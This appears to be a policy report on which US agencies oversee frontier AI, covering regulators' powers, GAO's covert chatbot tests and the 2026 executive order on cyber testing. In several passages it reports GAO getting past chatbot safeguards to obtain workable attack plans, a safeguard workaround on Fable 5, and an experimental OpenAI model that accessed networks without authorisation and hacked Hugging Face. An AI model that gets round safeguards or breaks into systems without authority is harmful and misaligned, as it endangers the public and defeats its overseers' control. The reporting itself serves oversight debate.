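GAO, whose definitions of duplication and overlap apply to all these agencies, has also tested AI models. In spring 2026 its staff tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan physical attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four produced plans that could work. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

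The chatbots' safeguards responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours, and GAO said the work might otherwise take weeks or months. The danger came from this speed, since the information itself was not new. An uplift study would give a firmer estimate of the time saved.

GAO covertly tested released chatbots with their safeguards on. The institutes also look for ways around safeguards, so this part of their work overlaps with GAO's. The test supports the weaker version of the duplication argument for public chatbots, because an audit office found serious weaknesses without special access. But the test came too late to affect the decision to release the chatbots, and more than two years after the institute began.

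### Which risks had an expert owner

Before June 2026, responsibility was clearest for nuclear risk, which NNSA handled. The NSA had similarly deep expertise in hacking, but its record of testing AI models is secret.

The government had many experts on chemical and biological weapons, but no single agency was in charge of the subject. Homeland Security knew about threats, the Energy Department had laboratories, and the health agencies had scientists. Biden gave the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute 210 days to agree on a roadmap for classified tests. They had to decide which tests mattered most, how to protect sensitive information, and how to make sure nobody mistook the tests for an attempt to develop weapons. No existing agency had everything the job required in 2023.

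Biden asked the institute to test for loss of control under the heading of "system autonomy", which covered whether models could carry out malicious acts by themselves or automate the development of other dangerous models. The public text of his memorandum gave no security agency a matching classified task.

The security agencies have since taken on part of this subject. Trump's memorandum directs them to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, but for their own missions. It does not make them responsible for a model that escapes its developer's test environment before any agency has bought it. NIST's current description of the institute does not list loss of control among its priorities either, so the US government no longer has a clearly named body responsible for this risk, which no older agency covered.

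## What sectoral and consumer-protection regulators could reach

Sectoral regulators and consumer-protection authorities have legal powers over companies that the US institute and the security agencies lack over AI developers. A medical regulator can keep a product off the market, and a consumer-protection authority can take a company to court. Critics who say existing law already covers the harms of AI base their argument on these powers. Whether the critics are right depends partly on whether the powers apply to the model itself or only to the products that companies build with it.

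### The argument for regulating uses

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that lawmakers should judge AI systems by their outputs, meaning how they perform in the world, and not by how developers build them. The right regulator then depends on what people use the AI for. A wrong sum is a nuisance in a homework app but could kill a patient in one that calculates insulin doses, and a medical regulator knows more about insulin than a new AI agency would.

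Thierer's precedent is computing, which the United States left to existing agencies, each in its own field, instead of setting up a "Federal Computer Commission". He counted 436 federal departments, many of them already looking at AI, and asked Congress to list their existing powers before creating more. Congress could then legislate in small pieces, for example with one bill on driverless cars and another on data privacy. He accepted that some agencies might need more money or training.

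People who want more regulation than Thierer does have also argued for using existing agencies. In *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged agencies to use every tool they had. Klarman and Conner (2024) wrote in *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* that everyone seemed to agree on starting with vigorous enforcement of existing laws. But they meant it as a start, and the think tank expected that new risks would sometimes need new federal responses. Supporting the use of existing agencies therefore does not necessarily mean opposing an institute.

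### Approval, recall and lawsuits

The strongest power is approval before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has it over many medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration has it over new aircraft designs. The company must supply evidence that the product is safe, and the regulator can refuse approval. Most AI devices, however, take a lighter route called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. In July 2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 AI devices that had taken this route, 96 percent of the total.

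Carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that a new car meets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's safety standards, and can sell it without asking permission. If the car turns out to have a dangerous defect, the agency can order a recall. If a driver-assistance system failed to detect parked fire engines, for example, thousands of cars might be on the road before anyone discovered the fault, but the agency could then make the company repair all of them. A developer can similarly change or withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

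The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not approve products, but it can act against deceptive or unfair conduct in most industries. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, set out the legal tests under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act:

- A practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim or leaves something out, the point is material, and it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably.
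- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. These powers cover far more products than the FDA's, but enforcers usually act after a product is on the market.

### What the regulators have done about AI

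The FDA has the longest record. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* put the agency's list at 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before. The true number may be higher. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive, because it relies on AI-related terms in public summaries.

None of those devices uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found growth concentrated in specialties that rely on images. A program that marks possible tumours on a scan does one task, and a tester can compare its marks with what doctors later find. A language model, by contrast, can respond to almost any question and may answer differently each time. The FDA's three decades of experience with AI are therefore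 little evidence of whether it could have tested frontier models in 2023.

The FDA is working out how to assess generative products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper proposing a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests, and its maker would then confirm the results in clinical settings. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in full. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A pilot programme already lets some companies skip premarket authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

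Patients, doctors and device makers sent the FDA hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). So three years after the US institute began, the FDA, the regulator with the strongest power over AI products, was still consulting on how to test generative ones.

The FTC's early AI cases were about ordinary deception. By mid-2024 it had acted against companies that used AI, though not frontier models, to run fake social media accounts and deceptive chatbots. In August 2023 it accused Automators of exaggerating what its AI tools could do, including its use of ChatGPT to write customer service scripts. Bullock and colleagues saw little sign that the FTC wanted a wider role in AI safety.

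In September 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to order seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots, which act as friends or confidants. The companies are Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The commission used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it demand confidential information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. According to the FTC resolution behind the inquiry, one subject is how companies "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment".

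Unlike an institute, the commission was asking companies about their tests rather than running its own. The study also moved more slowly than the industry it covered. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, reported in June 2026 that the findings were still to come. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that he had kept the list of companies short to avoid publishing a report on an industry that had already changed.

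State attorneys general have been more aggressive, though only recently. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's 2026 suit against Character Technologies as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states was investigating the company.

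On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia joined Florida in suing OpenAI. They accuse the company of breaking state consumer-protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The complaints cover dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence, and experimental models that hacked other companies. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

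No court has decided these claims, but such suits can change products, and the institute has never had comparable leverage over a company. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

### Three cases under existing law

How much a regulator can do depends on what the AI is for and when the danger appears. The table shows what regulators can do in three cases.

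| | AI diagnostic device | General chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice | Unreleased model that could help someone make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has jurisdiction | The FDA | The FTC and state attorneys general | No regulator has it clearly |
| When it begins | Before sale | Once the company offers the chatbot or makes claims about it | In most cases, after release or after harm |
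| Could the regulator test the model? | It can require evidence about the device, but may know little about the model inside | It can question the public version and demand records | Only if the developer agrees |

#### A diagnostic device

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, using a language model rented from a frontier developer. The FDA has jurisdiction because US law defines a medical device largely by its maker's intended use, and the company intends this tool for diagnosis. The agency can refuse authorisation if the company cannot show that the tool works.

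The model inside the tool is harder to reach. The FDA has acknowledged that generative products may query models "that are not themselves medical devices". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the company that makes the X-ray tool may not know how the model's developer trained or evaluated it, or when the developer will update it. An update could change how the tool reads X-rays even if the company hasn't changed its own software.

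The FDA has proposed a partial solution called a master file. A model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model, which the agency could consult when reviewing devices that use it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker giving the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that buys the capsules. But developers would take part voluntarily. The FDA could reject the X-ray tool if it knew too little about the model, but the model's developer would lose only one customer.

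The FDA would use even a full master file for a narrow purpose. It would want to know whether the model misses signs of pneumonia, and would have little reason to find out whether it can design a toxin. The institute tests for that danger but does not certify X-ray tools. Their methods could overlap somewhat, since both need benchmarks whose answers models have not seen, and a developer might have to describe the same model to both agencies. Sharing the general information would remove most of that burden.

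#### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority, even though a general chatbot may give the same medical answer as an approved device. Some health products also stay outside the agency's review. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. Patient advocates and some medical ethicists want the agency to oversee chatbots more broadly, because people ask them about their health whatever their makers intended.

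According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, a man is suing OpenAI for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine after he nearly died of a blood clot in the lung. ChatGPT at first told him to see a doctor. He alleges that it later dropped that advice, played down his symptoms, recommended specific drugs and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get help.

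If the FTC or a state proved those facts, it could try to show that OpenAI had acted unfairly. A delayed diagnosis is a substantial injury. OpenAI could reply that the man could have avoided it by going to a doctor, as the chatbot first told him to, and that accurate answers help many other users. The agency would then have to show that a reasonable person would have trusted the later advice, and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm.

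Deception may be easier to prove, because it depends on what the company told the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint contrasts OpenAI's statements about safety with ChatGPT's errors and cites LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections". EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges dangerous medical advice. The October suits also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

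A regulator's staff could test this chatbot without special access by opening an account and describing a patient's symptoms, much as GAO's staff asked four public chatbots for help with attacks. The regulator could also use subpoenas or the FTC's 6(b) powers to get the company's own test results. It is less clear that such a demand would make a company hand over a working model with its safeguards switched off.

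A successful case could lead to more testing. Bullock and colleagues point to the FTC's earlier campaign on data security, in which most companies settled and agreed to better practices and outside audits. In several cases, companies had to delete models built with illegally collected data. Bullock and colleagues thought the commission could seek similar terms with AI developers, one case at a time. This is the closest a consumer-protection authority could come to an institute's work. The authority would still need someone to do the audits, and it would reach only companies it had accused of breaking the law.

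#### A model that could help make a pathogen

Suppose a developer is training a model that can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, and nobody outside the company has used it. Several laws deal with dangerous pathogens, but none clearly covers the model.

The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The government can also sue to prevent either. A prosecutor could argue that releasing the model would be knowing assistance, but Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for this. Earlier cases typically involved people who had, or supposedly had, the biological agents themselves. If courts accepted the argument, the word "knowingly" might discourage testing, because a developer that had never looked for the danger would have a better defence.

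The Federal Select Agent Program looks more promising at first. Congress created it after the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. It lets the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture control who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. The law also requires HHS to set security measures that keep these agents from terrorists and other criminals. Some legal scholars think HHS could use this provision to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers' orders.

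HHS could in theory read the same words broadly enough to cover AI models. Bullock and colleagues thought this unlikely, because HHS reads its authority much more narrowly and lacks the resources and technical expertise to regulate frontier models in general. They thought it might be able to regulate specialised models for drug discovery or gene editing. But if HHS tried to license models on the basis of those words alone, courts would probably rule that it had exceeded its powers.

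The FTC can act against likely harm as well as past harm, and against a company whose product gives others the means to deceive people. Neither power fits a model that nobody can buy well, because the commission would have to explain how the model affects consumers. Commentators have also called section 5 of the FTC Act an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

More general powers can give the government information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests. The Commerce Department said it was requiring such reports by late January 2024. Until President Trump revoked the order, the government could demand the results of a company's own tests, which is different from testing the model itself.

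Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Licensing is a much larger task than the US institute's, so their conclusion does not prove that the institute was necessary. They rated export controls among the most promising existing powers, and the government used them in June 2026 to hold back some of Anthropic's models. But none of the health or consumer laws they examined gave a regulator a clear right to test whether an unreleased model could help someone work with pathogens.

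California, New York and Illinois have passed new laws on frontier AI, according to the advocacy group ARI. But ARI argues that no existing law requires developers' safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. A government that wanted to know about the dangerous model before its release would therefore mostly have to ask the developer for permission to test it, as the institute does.

### Harm in use and capability in the model

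Supporters of use-based regulation can reply that the third case reveals no gap, because a model does not make anyone ill by itself. Someone would have to ask it for the instructions, get the materials and grow the virus, and the law already forbids much of this. The same knowledge could help a vaccine researcher, so a rule against the capability would also block good uses. Thierer complained in 2024 that too much of the debate was about worst cases from science fiction.

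Scale AI's uplift study in biology and GAO's test of four public chatbots have since weakened that complaint. Both make it harder to dismiss the question without tests, though neither shows that a beginner could make a virus in a laboratory. A government needs to find out whether one could before a first attack happens.

The counter-reply is that some capabilities are part of the model itself and are present wherever it is used. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by researchers from universities, companies and think tanks, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that it is hard to prevent misuse of a model after its release, and that it is hard to stop the capabilities from spreading. If so, one developer can fix a problem in the model that police and health officials would otherwise have to catch in every user.

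Banks, hospitals and power companies have different regulators, but a model that can break into computers threatens the systems of all three. If each regulator tested the model for this skill, they would create the duplication that critics of the institutes want to avoid. A single test could inform all of them, and each could then decide what the result meant for its own industry. This favors testing the model centrally, though an existing security agency might do that just as well as an institute could.

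Harm can also arise before anyone uses a product. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. The next month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. A group of states had already demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show that it controlled them.

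Each side can find support in this episode. A state used consumer law to investigate an experimental model, so existing powers reach further than the third case might suggest. But no customer was using the model when it caused the damage, so rules about use would not have applied in time. The attorney general also started investigating only after the hack.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that regulation should mainly target the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than the models or their uses. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way. Such a regulator could examine how a company runs its internal tests, which product rules would not cover. This would be a bigger change than creating an institute, and it would need legal powers that the institutes were never meant to have.

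### Enforcement and testing

The institutes cannot approve a device, order a recall, impose a fine or sue, so they did not duplicate these regulators' enforcement work. A company that deceived its customers would face enforcement by the FTC or a state whether or not an institute had tested its model. The institutes and regulators overlapped only in finding out how models behave and how companies test them, and even there the regulators mostly asked about different harms.

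Regulators and the institute could use each other's work. A court deciding whether OpenAI misled people about "adequate" safety testing will need to know roughly what adequate testing involves, and the institute's published guidance could help. Its confidential results might be more useful, but the House Science Committee has proposed banning the use of developers' information for regulation. The ban would protect the institute's access but make enforcement harder.

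Thierer's later proposal keeps the institute. In testimony to another House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) wanted NIST and the institute to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. He also wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models, partly because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. States would still police harmful uses of AI under their general laws.

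## What happened when US security agencies took over part of the testing in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to measure how well advanced AI models can hack. This only partly tests the weaker version of the duplication argument, that existing agencies could have done the US institute's work. Trump moved some of the testing but left the institute running, so nobody can observe how the agencies would have managed without it.

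### The dispute over who should lead

The argument began in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. The government had no agreed procedure for such a model, and the institute was changing directors. According to Transformer, the White House intervened to remove Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Chris Fall then took over, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

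On 5 May the institute announced its three new testing agreements, and a few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Staff got no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The reason, according to Gold's later CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, was that the White House had said the announcement would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign. Officials also told the institute to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

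The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, proposed a new testing centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department resisted because it already had the institute. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a third, pro-industry faction. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser, suggested that future models might go through a process like the FDA's for new drugs, but colleagues quickly played down the idea.

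Some outsiders wanted the intelligence agencies involved but did not want them to replace the institute. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools, but he also wanted a role for Commerce. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, wrote that the intelligence agencies had deep expertise in cybersecurity and the institute had a head start in testing models. Uren thought the agencies should contribute to the testing but not run it, partly because the NSA does not specialize in chemical and biological weapons.

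The NSA was already testing Mythos by the time Himes spoke in mid-May, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). So at least by 2026, and at least where hacking was concerned, an older agency could get a new frontier model and start testing it within weeks.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump postponed the order once and signed it on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a process with four parts:

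1. Benchmark: the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified way of measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. Threshold: the government sets the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This level is also secret.
3. Designation: the NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
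4. Access: the developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

Suppose a company is finishing a model that it suspects can break into computers better than anything on sale. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the government may have it for 30 days before a few partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses. The public gets the model after the partners do, so officials could in principle see it well over a month before its public launch.

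All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days.

The order does not name the institute. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework for access. But the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about which models are covered. The Treasury may have been made a lead agency more because of politics than because of any experience in testing models. The *Wall Street Journal* described the order as a win for the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and for Cairncross.

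The order also relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing also warned that developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find some risks. The order leaves open whether the existing agencies had a suitable team or would have to build one, a cost that critics of the institutes might have hoped to avoid by using those agencies.

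Another objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. The institute had its own tests and its own access to the models, so it could have checked for errors, but the order gives it no right to see the classified results.

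### The pause in publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The institute was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The *Journal*'s report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, linked the instruction to growing concern that models like Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, which would make the security agencies the ones duplicating an existing body.

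The White House said little in public to defend the pause, but it can be defended on security grounds. Foreign spies could use a detailed report on an unreleased model to decide which model to steal, and criminals could use it to learn which skills to look for once the model came out. A published threshold would also help a developer who wanted to keep a model just below it.

Senator Ted Budd accepted much of this in his letter of 26 June, which argued for joint work and publication. He shared the administration's concern that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with models. But his office also pointed out that publication has a practical use, because a business that reads about the security flaws in DeepSeek's models can choose a different product.

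The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different documents. Secrecy is easy to justify for a working attack or for the threshold, but much harder for a comparison of models that anyone can download. The administration seems to have partly accepted this distinction, since the institute and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and the DualChem chemistry benchmark followed in October. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November was therefore too sweeping when it said the institute "has stopped publishing its research".

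The public mainly lost the prospect of regular reports on American models. The institute had published few before the pause. The United States could have followed the example of UK AISI, whose Zero Energy results showed defenders how capable GPT-6.2 Astra was without giving attackers a method.

### The June export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further, using different powers to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

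The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, an established agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, imposed the ban. It reportedly acted after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It said officials had described the problem only verbally, and that the method amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. It also said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger, but outsiders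 could not compare the two accounts because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

The institute seems to have tested the model only days before the ban, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities. Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, which resulted from a contest among advisers with access to the president. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore the models.

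The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for and deal with security risks. Coleman reports that the company also strengthened Fable's filters. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 only to some American organisations. In the same period, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners until 9 July at the government's request.

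The export bureau had a power that the institute lacked, and critics of the institute could cite the ban as proof that an older agency can act without an institute. But the bureau needed someone to judge how serious the weakness was, and a team in its own department had just examined the model. If Transformer's account is right, the government had the relevant expertise but made little use of it. Moving the testers to another agency would not necessarily have changed that.

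The ban also hindered the NSA, which Trump had just put in charge of cyber benchmarks. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. In early November, Cairncross's office refused to release key documents about it, although it had reached an agreement with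 a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Citing people familiar with the government's meeting with companies, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log every use, and even the developer's own employees may have limited access. A group of officials conducts the review, rather than one agency.

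The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Most of the institute's published assessments are of Chinese models of this type, so the framework does not duplicate that work. A government that relied on the framework alone would learn nothing about the latest DeepSeek or Moonshot release.

The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. Adam Thierer, who wants existing agencies to regulate the uses of AI, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants stronger federal oversight, said the work belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it. Thierer's objection complicates the argument that AI safety institutes duplicate existing agencies. Using existing agencies was supposed to avoid new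 bureaucracy, but companies can find it hard to refuse these agencies' requests, even when compliance is voluntary.

### What the NSA has done

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly, "We want access to all the models", but he did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. Defense One noted that "access" might mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside the government or using a model to test classified networks. An agency could do all three without doing the institute's work of measuring a new model's dangers for its developer.

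The NSA uses the AI capabilities it is supposed to assess. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. That experience should help the NSA recognise a dangerous model. It could also give the agency mixed motives, because a model that is good at breaking into foreign networks is useful to the NSA as well as dangerous to the public.

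The fullest account of the NSA's testing appeared on 6 December. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If the report is accurate, the security agencies now have an influence over releases that the institute never had, whatever the order says about licensing. But VandeHei doesn't name the models the NSA slowed or say what its testers found.

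VandeHei also described a case that suited the NSA well. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and the institute that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, the codes that keep data private. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all three paused. The NSA then published a warning and guidance for companies on upgrading their encryption.

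This is the best evidence from 2026 that an older agency can handle a risk from frontier AI. Making and breaking codes is the NSA's field, and it would be hard to argue that the institute's staff of about 30 should have led the response. However, the companies found and reported the problem. The NSA showed that it could understand the danger and act on it, which is a different job from testing every new model before release.

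### The task force and the move toward the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and the operators of critical infrastructure. Its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence. VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden work on AI had almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. The appointment put coordination close to the part of government where Cairncross, in May, had wanted to put testing.

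*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from the announcement. CISA's main job is helping critical infrastructure defend itself, and four months earlier Trump had made it one of the three agencies in charge of the cyber benchmark. The government was still changing its mind about which existing agencies should do what.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then Fall had resigned after a few months, and NIST's head was also serving as the institute's acting director. Some critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

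The new arrangement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the NSA had made the institute redundant. If the White House no longer needed the institute's staff, it could have let the institute shrink. It may have wanted their advice or control over what they said.

### What changed hands

The order gave agencies new duties, but it did not transfer the institute's staff or its agreements with developers. The changes look smaller when broken down by type of work.

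| Work | Before June 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber tests | The NSA | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA; the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| Unclassified cyber tests | The US institute | The US institute, with less say in policy |
| Biological and chemical tests | The US institute, with help from other agencies | The US institute; the order names no other lead |
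| Loss-of-control tests | The US institute, under Biden's memorandum | Nobody clearly named |
| Assessments of open-weight Chinese models | The US institute | The US institute |
| Public reports on American models | The US institute, rarely | Paused in June |

Biden had already told the NSA in 2024 to run classified cyber tests. Trump's order added a formal threshold, a way for developers to offer their models and a decision for the NSA's director to make. The institute mainly lost its central role in the system, rather than a set of tests.

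The order bases its threshold on cyber skills and does not mention biology or chemistry. It would therefore give the government no claim to early access to a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at guiding a beginner through growing a virus. The August framework might cover such a model, since it reportedly refers to national security risks in general. If it doesn't, the government would depend on the institute's separate agreements to see the model before release.

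The new process is even less suited to dealing with loss of control. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, a cyber benchmark could have shown that OpenAI's agents were able to carry it out, but not whether they would do so without being asked. That requires a different kind of test, like UK AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra. The order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not address models that break in without being asked.

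### How far the agencies relied on the institute

The NSA's new role is weaker evidence against the institute if the agency borrowed the institute's tests and staff. The public evidence on whether it did is mixed. CNN's sources said that the NSA already worked with the institute, and Transformer reported that the institute would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. The institute's agreements allow evaluators from other agencies to join its tests, and the companies took their encryption findings to both the NSA and the institute. But officials had kept the institute out of meetings between agencies, and the NSA had its own AI Security Center and early access to Mythos. No public document shows whose tasks are in the classified benchmark.

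People close to the government also disagree about who has the right staff. Some told CNN that only the institute was properly staffed for the work. VandeHei wrote that only the NSA had the skill and personnel to attack top models and find their weaknesses. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters complex, but neither report gives the number who test AI models. The two claims may refer to different skills, since the NSA has far more people who understand hacking, while the institute's specialists know how to measure a language model.

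Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that the institute was essential for tests that only a government can run, such as checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. This example arguably favours the NSA, which has more secrets to check against. But according to some of CNN's sources, the NSA's rules for handling secrets would complicate the work. A developer's engineers cannot fix a weakness if they lack the clearance to read about it. NNSA's list of warning signs helped Anthropic avoid the same problem.

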